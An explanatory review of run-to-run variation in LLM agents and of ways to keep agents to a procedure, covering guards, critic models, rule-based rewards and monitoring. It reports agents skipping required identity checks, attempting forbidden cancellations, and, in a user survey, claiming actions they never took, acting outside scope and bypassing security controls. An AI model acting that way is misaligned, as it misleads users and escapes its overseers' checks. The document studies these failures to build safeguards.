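A language model can give different replies to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

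The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first sum, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the server's additions. A token's score can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

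Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The change slowed a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for a later version. Storing numbers with more digits also reduces the variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

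Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much the results of bug-fixing agents varied between runs. They tested 12 combinations of model, surrounding program and temperature, running each ten times on 500 tasks. At temperature 0, one agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across runs.

Lowering the temperature to 0 mostly delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of that difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. The lower temperature also cut the same model's average success from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the two surrounding programs, but it made no clear difference to a larger model, Devstral 2.

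In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same. One run then continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run guessed the right file and searched only there, but put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. We can't tell whether the early difference in wording caused the failure, because the runs later differed in many other ways.

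### Changes in the environment

An agent's tools can also return different results for the same call. A web page may have changed, a database may have new entries, or a service may be down. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, isolated this variation in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of GPT-4o ReAct trajectories, without a model, so the commands were identical to those in the original runs.

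They first restored the archive's stated settings, including its random seed. In a second set of replays, they also reset the random-number generator before every step.

| What had to match the original run (cases out of 71) | Stated settings | Generator reset at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
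| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

With the stated settings, the first mismatch in 25 cases was in the printed expiry times of login tokens, the temporary passes an app issues at login. AppWorld chooses these times at random. Only 1 of the 30 runs with at least two login requests matched on everything, while all 41 other runs did. The different text rarely affected the outcome because the recorded commands stayed the same, but a live agent would have read that text and might have acted on it.

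Some differences don't appear in the output. Liu and Lu found two replays of one run that had both passed every check. In one replay, each of 20 logins had produced a new token, while in the other they had all produced the same token. They then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. In the first replay, the first token could still be used to add a playlist, but in the second, the logout had cancelled it and the app refused. An agent continuing from these two apparently identical situations could get opposite results from the same plan.

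These cases show that a fixed model and a fixed seed aren't enough to repeat a run, but they come from one old version of AppWorld, so they can't show how common such hidden differences are elsewhere. An agent's program may also retrieve different documents or add a new date to the prompt, so the model can receive different input even when the user types the same request.

### Measuring how alike runs are

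The simplest measure of variation is the number of distinct action sequences in a set of runs. Suppose an agent runs three times and calls its tools in the orders A-B-C, A-B-C and A-C. That makes two distinct sequences. The count would still be two if the third run were D-E-F, even though that run shares no tools with the others.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, uses a measure that captures this difference, called tool sequence similarity. It compares every pair among $N$ runs:

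$$\text{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{j<j'}\left(1-\frac{\text{EditDist}(s_j,s_{j'})}{\max(|s_j|,|s_{j'}|)}\right)$$

Here $s_j$ is the sequence of tool names in run $j$, $|s_j|$ is its length, and the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. A-B-C becomes A-C with one deletion, and the longer sequence has three calls, so their similarity is $1 - 1/3$, or 0.67. The two identical runs have a similarity of 1. The average over the three pairs is $(1 + 0.67 + 0.67)/3$, or 0.78. If the third run were D-E-F instead, the average would be 0.33.

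Two runs can call the same tools with different arguments. Yagubyan's argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in two runs. If $F$ and $F'$ are the sets of argument names and values in the two calls, the score for that position is:

$$\frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|}$$

Suppose both runs create a calendar event with the same date and time, but one titles it "Design Review" and the other "Design review with Bob". They share two of four distinct argument values, so they score 0.5, even though only one of the three arguments differs.

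Calls to different tools score 0, so argument consistency also drops when an agent skips a step. For example, comparing A-B-C with A-C pairs B with C in the second position, which scores 0. Even if the three runs above had passed identical arguments to every tool they shared, the average over all seven compared positions would be 5/7, or 0.71.

Neither measure depends on whether the agent succeeded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the consistency of outcomes, of actions and of costs as separate properties.

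### The chance that every run succeeds

For outcomes, the usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. If the probability of success on task $i$ is $\rho_i$, the average over $M$ tasks is:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^k$$

An agent's average success rate isn't enough to calculate its chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The following agents all succeed 80% of the time on average, but their chances of eight straight successes are very different.

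| Success on individual tasks | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 17% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the rest | 80% | 51% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, the reliable half contributes 50 points and the other half adds less than one, since $0.6^8$ is about 1.7%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) therefore stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that evaluators should calculate the measure for each task before averaging.

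The true probabilities are unknown, so an evaluator runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes, $c$. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, which gives 22%. Raising the observed success rate of 80% to the fifth power gives 33%. This shortcut overestimates on average because it effectively lets the same successful run count more than once.

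Real agents usually fall somewhere between the rows of the table above. In the software experiments, Devstral 2, run in one program, solved 63.5% of tasks on average and 49.1% in all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 10% every time, so most of its successes came from tasks it could solve reliably. DeepSWE-preview, run in the other program, was less dependable. It averaged 34.4%, but solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% every time.

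Newer models also vary between runs. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild a circuit by experimenting with its inputs and outputs. Two attempts at the same task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, though these figures are rough because there were only 18 tasks. When the agents received guidance about the circuit's function, the gaps shrank to 11.0 and 7.1 points.

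An agent's average score can stay steady despite this variation because successes and failures on individual tasks largely cancel out. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, GPT-5.4's overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points across three complete repetitions. Even if 500 tasks were each decided by a coin toss, the overall score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

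More runs also can't make up for a small number of tasks. If evaluators run each of $M$ tasks $N$ times, and the tasks are a random sample of those an agent will face, the variance of the average success rate $\bar p$ is:

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks. Extra runs of each task shrink the second term but do not change $\tau^2$. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 points, whereas treating the 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

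### Ten runs of a ReAct agent on each question

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested a ReAct agent repeatedly on the same HotpotQA questions. The agent could search for titles among ten paragraphs, retrieve a paragraph, or finish with an answer. Each of four models answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, which is much more lenient than the exact match used in the original ReAct experiments.

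| Model | Accuracy (%) | Distinct sequences in 10 runs | Accuracy with 1–2 sequences (%) | Accuracy with 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 2.3 | 86.4 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 2.4 | 85.9 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 3.2 | 86.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 4.2 | 82.3 | 64.7 |

Every model was much more accurate on questions where its runs took similar paths. This is partly because hard questions produce both wrong answers and long searches. To control for this, Mehta measured each question's difficulty by the four models' average accuracy on it. The link between varied paths and wrong answers then remained fairly strong for Gemini (a partial correlation of −0.49), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each), and disappeared for Claude (0.01). Mehta says the gap survives these controls, which is true for three of the four models.

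On the 36 hardest questions, three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they were consistent. The scoring caused part of this gap. For example, it rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". When answers were scored by the words they shared with the reference, consistent runs did better for all four models. Still, about 70% of the consistent answers marked wrong on these questions were real errors.

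Llama's runs had taken different actions by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Mehta also reports agreement between pairs of runs at each step, which was 74% for Claude at the second step. The two Claude figures can't both be right for the same definition of an action, so the agreement measure may also count differences in what the agent searched for. Agreement at the second step was no better than guessing, or only slightly better, at predicting whether the final answer would be correct.

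A smaller test varied the temperature, using 20 questions and five runs of each.

| Distinct sequences in 5 runs | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Claude and Gemini became fully repeatable at temperature 0, but GPT-5 and Llama didn't. No model's accuracy changed by more than two points, so making the runs more alike didn't make them more accurate. A temperature above 0 doesn't guarantee variation. Gemini initially took identical actions in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, and only varied after Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

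### Voting, and answering only when runs agree

A developer can run the agent several times on each question and take the most common answer, or accept an answer only if all the runs agree and otherwise pass the question to a person. Mehta simulated both methods with three runs per question.

| Model | One run, accuracy (%) | Majority of three (%) | All three agree, accuracy (%) | Share of questions answered (%) |
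|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting gained at most two points, compared with 5 to 17 in earlier work on arithmetic and common-sense questions without tools. Mehta attributes the smaller gain to systematic errors, since a wrong early action commits the rest of the run to a wrong path. That is plausible, but Yao and colleagues also gained only four points on HotpotQA by voting over 21 answers without tools, so the type of question may matter as much as the agent loop.

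Requiring agreement worked much better for three of the models, but it left many questions unanswered. Out of 100 questions, Claude would answer about 62, getting 54 right and 8 wrong. A single run would get 81 or 82 right and 18 or 19 wrong. Selective answering cuts the wrong answers by more than half but leaves 38 questions for someone else, most of which the agent would have got right. This suits a task where an error is much worse than a referral.

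Some of those referrals may be unnecessary. For about 16% of questions, no two of Claude's three answers matched. That rate is surprisingly high for a model with Claude's accuracy, so the comparison probably counted some differences in wording as disagreement.

Disagreement between runs was still a better warning of a wrong answer than the model's own confidence rating. Given one question that an agent got wrong and one that it got right, disagreement identified the wrong one 65 to 74% of the time for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. Confidence ratings did so 48 to 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

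Comparing runs on the same input cannot reveal an error that every run makes. Mehta found that, depending on the model, runs on 5.5 to 10% of questions followed at most two distinct action sequences and gave a wrong majority answer. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Claude made fewer errors overall, but comparing its runs would expose a smaller share of them.

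### The same tools with different arguments

Yagubyan studied agents with native tool calling. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs at temperature 1. The agents had ten simulated tools, including ones for email, calendars and product data. Each tool always returned the same result for the same call, so differences between runs came from the models.

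Average tool sequence similarity was 0.87 and average argument consistency was 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents have learned stable procedures but fill in the details differently each time. This is reasonable, because an agent can word an email in many ways but usually has few sensible orders for its calls. But the gap between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are on different scales and, as the A-B-C example shows, a skipped step can lower argument consistency even if every argument is the same.

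Four of the 19 requests were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Tool sequence similarity was 0.79 on these requests and 0.89 on the others, and argument consistency was 0.52 and 0.72 respectively. The paper argues that clearer requests would improve consistency more than a better model would, but its figures don't show this. It reports the effect of vagueness as a difference of 0.74 standard deviations and the effect of the model as 8% of the variation in argument consistency. When we convert the first figure to the same scale, vagueness also explains about 8%. The comparison is also based on only four vague requests.

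Runs were correct 90.2% of the time when tool sequence similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% of the time when it was lower. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness. These results partly follow from how Yagubyan scored the runs. A run failed if it left out a required tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one would have both lower similarity and more failures. The rules for arguments were looser. For instance, an email announcing a new meeting time had to contain "3pm" but could otherwise use any wording. A different refund amount or customer ID, however, would usually be an error.

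When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps about 60% of the time. However, even the hardest tasks averaged only about three calls, so there were usually few later steps where runs could first differ.

In both repeated-run studies, a Llama model varied most, and varied actions were linked to wrong results. Only Mehta controlled for difficulty, and the link then became much weaker for most models. Yagubyan's models averaged 1.6 to 3.3 distinct action sequences in ten runs, somewhat fewer than Mehta's 2.3 to 4.2 despite the higher temperature, perhaps because Yagubyan's tasks were shorter. Yagubyan's prompt contained no demonstrations, so that study can't show whether demonstrations would make runs more alike.

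### Consistency across tasks

An agent might repeat itself on one task but work quite differently on the next. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this in 9,191 trajectories from six software agents. They described each run by 12 features, such as its length, its error rate and the share of steps spent editing files. A program learned to predict success from these features, and the researchers recorded how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction for each run. If $\phi_i$ is the resulting list of 12 contributions for run $i$, their measure over $k$ runs is the average similarity in direction between pairs of lists:

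$$\text{BCM} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\phi_i\cdot\phi_j}{\|\phi_i\|\,\|\phi_j\|}$$

| Model | Across different tasks | Repeated attempts at one task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The Llama agents were more consistent across repeated attempts at one task than across different tasks, so tests that only repeat a single task would miss much of their variation. GPT-4o, the sixth agent, had too few repeated attempts to compare. The large gap between Claude and Llama is less reliable. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, without the prediction step, the gap disappeared and all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54. All the Llama agents also ran in the same surrounding program, which may explain part of the gap.

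It's also unclear how much consistency across tasks is desirable. Fixing a typing error takes different work from fixing a flaw in a program's design. Both should include any required step, such as running the tests before submitting the fix, but a similarity score over 12 general features can't isolate that step.

### Consistent runs that break the rules

None of these measures compares a run with the prompt. Suppose a shop's policy requires an agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. In all ten runs, one agent looks up the order and issues the refund without verifying the customer. Another agent verifies the customer before looking up the order in five runs and immediately afterward in the other five.

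| Agent | Distinct sequences | Tool sequence similarity | Runs that follow the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never verifies | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Verifies before or after the look-up | 2 | 0.63 | 100% |

An agent that breaks the policy in every run looks perfectly consistent. It may also have a perfect pass^10, because a run can succeed even if the agent skips a required check. Two small models repeated their lapses in all five runs of the *MANTRA* retail task.

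To measure adherence, an evaluator can check whether each run followed the rule, as *MANTRA* does, and count those that did as successes in the pass^k formula.

Yagubyan suggests monitoring an agent by recording its usual sequence of calls and flagging any run whose first two calls differ. If the agent usually skips the identity check, the recorded sequence will omit it, and the monitor will flag only the rare run in which the agent verifies the customer.

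## Methods that make agents keep to a procedure, and what they leave for deployment

A developer who wants an agent to verify every customer before a refund can train the model to do it, have a second model review its actions, or write a program that blocks the refund until the customer is verified. Training makes verification more likely, while a correctly written program prevents any refund without it.

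### Training on successful trajectories

In the original ReAct work, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories that ended in a correct answer. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted in any of the four basic ways, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat the full-sized PaLM prompted in the same ways. But they selected the trajectories by their answers, so a run that skipped a step and still got the answer right could become training data.

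Many developers follow this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can undo part of it. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images, with one tool for zooming in and one for running code. They made three training sets of 2,000 trajectories, which differed in the number of tool calls per tool-using trajectory. They then trained the three resulting models with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers.

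| Calls per tool-using trajectory | Reasoning before each call (tokens) | Runs that use a tool, before → after reinforcement learning (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 67.7 → 75.0 | 67.7 |
| 2 or 3 | 302 | 58.5 → 20.8 | 67.7 |
| 4 or more | 161 | 50.6 → 5.4 | 66.2 |

During reinforcement learning, the model trained on the longest tool sequences almost stopped using tools. It had previously scored 63.5% without access to tools and only 43.5% with access, so giving them up was an improvement.

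Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealised model of the training, in which the probability of each possible run grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average accuracy $A$. Let $I$ be the share of runs that use a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those runs and $D$ the accuracy of the others. The share then changes at the rate $I(C-A)$. Since $A = IC + (1-I)D$, this becomes:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

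Tool use declines whenever runs with tools do worse than runs without them, however many examples of tool use the model saw earlier. By the same equation, this training does not reinforce a step that never affects the answer, such as an identity check in a simulator where every customer is honest.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the longest trajectories taught poor tool use because they contained so little reasoning before each call. They cut the set of long trajectories to the 320 tool-using ones with the most reasoning per call, and repeated these so that the model trained on about as much text as before. Final accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random selection with a similar mix of tools, sources and lengths reached 68.4%, so more than half of the gain did not come from selecting for reasoning. The remaining 1.4 points could easily change if someone repeated the training.

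In a second, more direct test, Hu and colleagues used a larger filtered set and deleted sentences from the middle of the reasoning before each call, leaving the calls and results unchanged. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. The reasoning seems to have helped the model use tools well, since the filtered and unfiltered models were about equally accurate without tools, but access to tools raised the filtered model's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the unfiltered model's by 2.7.

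### Rewarding the procedure itself

A developer can add required steps to a reward that ignores them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses rules about the order and content of tool calls in a form of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A program checks a recorded run against the rules, without a language model as judge.

In one test run, the agent had to get a list of numbers from `tool_a`, process each one with `tool_b` and add up the results with `tool_d`. Because the tool names are generic, the model can't guess the procedure from them.

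| Position | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `tool_a(seed=42)` | 8, 2, 46 |
| 1 | `tool_b(i=8, j=0)` | 11 |
| 2 | `tool_b(i=2, j=0)` | 11 |
| 3 | `tool_b(i=46, j=0)` | 11 |
| 4 | `tool_d(numbers=[11, 11, 11])` | 33 |

The rule that the agent must process every number is:

$$\forall x \in D:\ \text{CalledWith}(\text{tool\_b}, \{i: x\})$$

Here $D$ is the list that `tool_a` returned. The program substitutes 8, 2 and 46 for $x$ in turn, finds a matching call each time, and marks the rule as satisfied. Suppose the agent had processed only the 8, guessed that the other results would also be 11, and passed three elevens to `tool_d`. The guess would be right, because `tool_b` returns 11 whenever $j$ is 0. The final answer would still be 33, but the rule would fail for 2 and 46.

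Each rule $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$. If $V$ is the set of rules that a run violates, its compliance score is:

$$\text{compliance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Elkoussy and Perez used this score to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 300 short examples. Half of the reward came from the score, a quarter from answer correctness, and a quarter from similarity to a reference trajectory.

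| Test | Compliance, before → after | Correct answers, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns absent from training | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7 → 46.2 |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1 → 61.5 |
| Full benchmark of longer tasks | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13.4 → 57.2 |

The model also needed only 9.1 calls per run on the full benchmark, compared with 50.5 before training. It apparently learned something about following procedures in general, since it improved with tool names it had never seen. But it solved none of the tasks that put branches inside nested loops. We can't credit the whole improvement to the rules, because the reward also favoured correct answers and the reference trajectory. The tools did simple arithmetic and never failed, so the test environment was much cleaner than a real company's systems.

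Even after training, the average run broke rules that made up about a fifth of the total weight. That may be tolerable when the rules set the order in which an agent reads files, but not when they require an identity check.

### A second model that can refuse

In an ordinary ReAct agent, the model that proposes an action also decides whether to execute it and when the task is finished. *DeReAct* gives those two decisions to other models. A critic reads each proposed command and can block it if it breaks a rule or has invalid syntax. After each command, a context manager rewrites a short record of what the results have established, leaving out the main model's unverified reasoning. The run can end only when the context manager finds enough evidence in that record.

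The researchers compared this design with plain ReAct on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The main model made three attempts at each task.

| Main model | GAIA, ReAct → *DeReAct* (%) | SWE-bench Verified, ReAct → *DeReAct* (%) | Mean cost per GAIA run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 → 41.4 | 37.0 → 44.0 | $0.02 → $3.67 |
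| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 → 54.5 | 48.9 → 54.1 | $0.57 → $5.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 → 62.6 | 65.9 → 65.6 | $1.70 → $4.85 |

The gains shrink as the main model gets stronger, and Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be due to chance. Sonnet, the next stronger model after Qwen, scored nine points higher on GAIA with plain ReAct than Qwen did with the two checkers, and it cost less than a sixth as much. A few very long runs inflate the mean costs, but the median costs fall in the same order.

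A poor checker can lower an agent's success rate. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, managed the context for Opus, success on SWE-bench fell by 4.7 points. The researchers reduced this loss to 1.1 points by improving the instructions for judging completion and letting Opus see more of its recent history, and to 0.3 by having Opus manage the context as well. With Qwen as the main model, the context manager rejected about 93% of proposed final answers on both benchmarks. Without the critic, the context manager raised success by 4.9 points on GAIA but lowered it by 3.5 on SWE-bench, so a checker's rejection rate is a poor measure of its value.

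For Opus, the benefit was in how it reached its answers, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. A language model that judged the GAIA runs found complete evidence in 69.7% of them, up from 61.3%, and found that Opus admitted guessing in 15.1%, down from 21.0%. This could justify the extra cost if someone needs to be able to check the evidence later.

### Guards in code

The critic in *DeReAct* is a language model and can misjudge a command. A guard is ordinary code that inspects a proposed call and the current data, then allows or refuses the call.

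In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request, even when the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) observed in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error. They added four guards to the tasks, which raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The improvement was almost the same when they repeated the experiment with three times as many runs.

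Nearly all of this came from one guard. Reddy and colleagues checked whether each refusal was right by comparing the refused call with a reference solution.

| What the guard requires | Calls refused | Refused correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent must have read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 |
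| The number of passengers must stay the same | 9 | 9 |

The baggage guard shows that code can enforce a mistaken rule consistently. Before deploying a new guard, a developer should therefore run it on recorded calls and count how many correct ones it would have refused.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents 45 rules for all three τ²-bench companies, written in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its guard allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all necessary data is present. The paper proves that the program applies the rules exactly as written. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules capture each company's policy or whether the data the guard reads is accurate.

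The researchers tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and with it they carried out none. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 5.6% to 6.5% of guarded ones. Some of these flags are probably mistakes, but others may concern parts of the policy that they didn't turn into code.

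LEANGUARD blocks a call if it can't evaluate a rule, whereas Reddy and colleagues' program lets the call through if a guard crashes. Blocking is safer when the call issues a refund, but letting a harmless look-up through keeps a bug in the guard from stopping the agent.

A guard can block a call made too early but can't make an agent make a call it has forgotten, and most of the failed checks in *MANTRA* came from missing calls. Elkoussy and Perez point out that a rule such as "every opened file must eventually be closed" can't be broken until the run ends, since the agent could still close the file. But a developer can treat ending the run as a call with its own preconditions. In the case of Sophia, the airline customer who cancelled two bookings, the program could keep the conversation open until the agent had looked up both bookings again.

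### What refusals and fixed workflows cost

A refused call helps the customer only if the agent then finds a permitted way forward. In one airline task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), a program rejected calls to tools that were not currently available. After 78% of the rejections, the model chose an available tool on its next turn; after the rest, it asked the user for clarification. But picking another tool from a list is easier than finding a permitted alternative to a forbidden cancellation.

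Sankar and colleagues measured how much it helps to explain a guard's refusals. Average success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% when the refusal message included only the fact that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also included the broken rule and a hint. The last figure isn't significantly different from the first. Four of the five models did better with explanations, but the largest did worse (71.2% against 75.9%).

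Guards raised success in one study and slightly lowered it in the other, probably because the agents differed in how often they broke the rules. GPT-4o-mini attempted many forbidden cancellations, each of which could make the final database incorrect. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden changes in only 28 unguarded runs, so their guard had few failures to prevent and could still interfere elsewhere.

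A very strict guard can stop most legitimate work. In a separate test of malicious instructions, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Only telecom was unaffected, because none of its ordinary tasks required changing data.

Compliance also depends on how the program responds to repeated violations. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's settings, the program blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Compliance improved for five of seven models, most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 0.60 to 0.87), and fell slightly for the two that had complied best without the blocking. In a stricter setting, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models complied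 less in this setting than with no enforcement, because an unfinished run also fails the rules about its remaining steps.

A fixed workflow controls more than a guard does, because the program chooses every step and calls the model only for particular jobs. In the cloud investigations by Jha and colleagues, this worked much better than putting the same procedure in the prompt. But someone has to anticipate each kind of request. A cancellation workflow that starts by asking for a booking number would not have suited Sophia, who first needed help working out which of her seven bookings clashed. A guard would leave that conversation to the model and intervene only at the cancellation. People in the tourist-booking study by Elizabeth and colleagues were also less satisfied with the hand-written system than with the ReAct agent.

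### How small slips add up

Suppose an agent slips with probability $s$ at each of $n$ steps, and a guard catches a share $c$ of the slips. If slips are independent and the agent always recovers from a refusal, the chance of a run without an uncaught slip is:

$$\big(1 - s(1-c)\big)^n$$

| Steps | 98% adherence per step, no guard | With a guard that catches nine slips in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99% |
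| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |

Over 20 steps, the guard cuts the share of runs with an uncaught slip from 33% to 4%. Without a guard, the developer would have to raise the agent's adherence from 98% to 99.8% per step to get the same result.

In practice, slips aren't independent. In the airline tests, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of runs. If every run had the same chance of success, it would have succeeded five times in a row on 0.2% of tasks, but it did so on 8.0%. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, and slips can likewise be concentrated in certain runs. If a tenth of runs have a 20% chance of a slip at each step and the rest have none, the average is still 2% per step, but about 90% of 20-step runs have no slips. Within a run, one error can also make the next more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found.

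A guard's misses also cluster, because a program with no rule for a step misses every slip there. Suppose a guard catches every slip at 18 of 20 steps but has no rule for the other two, where half of all slips occur. If the average slip rate is 2% per step, each of those two steps goes wrong 10% of the time, and only 81% of runs are free of uncaught slips. This is a realistic concern because the steps hardest to express in code, such as judging whether a document is genuine, may also be the ones where the model slips most.

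Wrong refusals add up in the same way. If a guard wrongly refuses 1% of correct calls, 18% of 20-step runs will include at least one wrong refusal.

### What users of agents report

Tests with simulated customers can't show which departures from a procedure bother people in practice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had a language model search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, from January 2025 to June 2026, for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. The model found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts.

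| Reported failure | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent kept running without making progress | 15.4 |
| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0 |
| It departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5 |
| It reported actions it had not taken | 10.3 |
| It worked outside the scope of the task | 7.5 |
| It took a consequential action without asking | 4.2 |
| It asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2 |

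The combined share of complaints about ignored instructions, abandoned plans and other planning problems fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the period, while the share about agents that wasted resources or stopped too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models now follow instructions better and that people give them longer tasks. The figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they are shares of complaints and most of the posts came from programmers.

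Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five kinds of failure. Failures that users rated as more severe also tended to be rated as harder to notice. Users rated both taking consequential actions without asking and bypassing a security control as relatively severe and hard to notice. Each failure received only 14 to 17 ratings, so the exact order is uncertain. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it.

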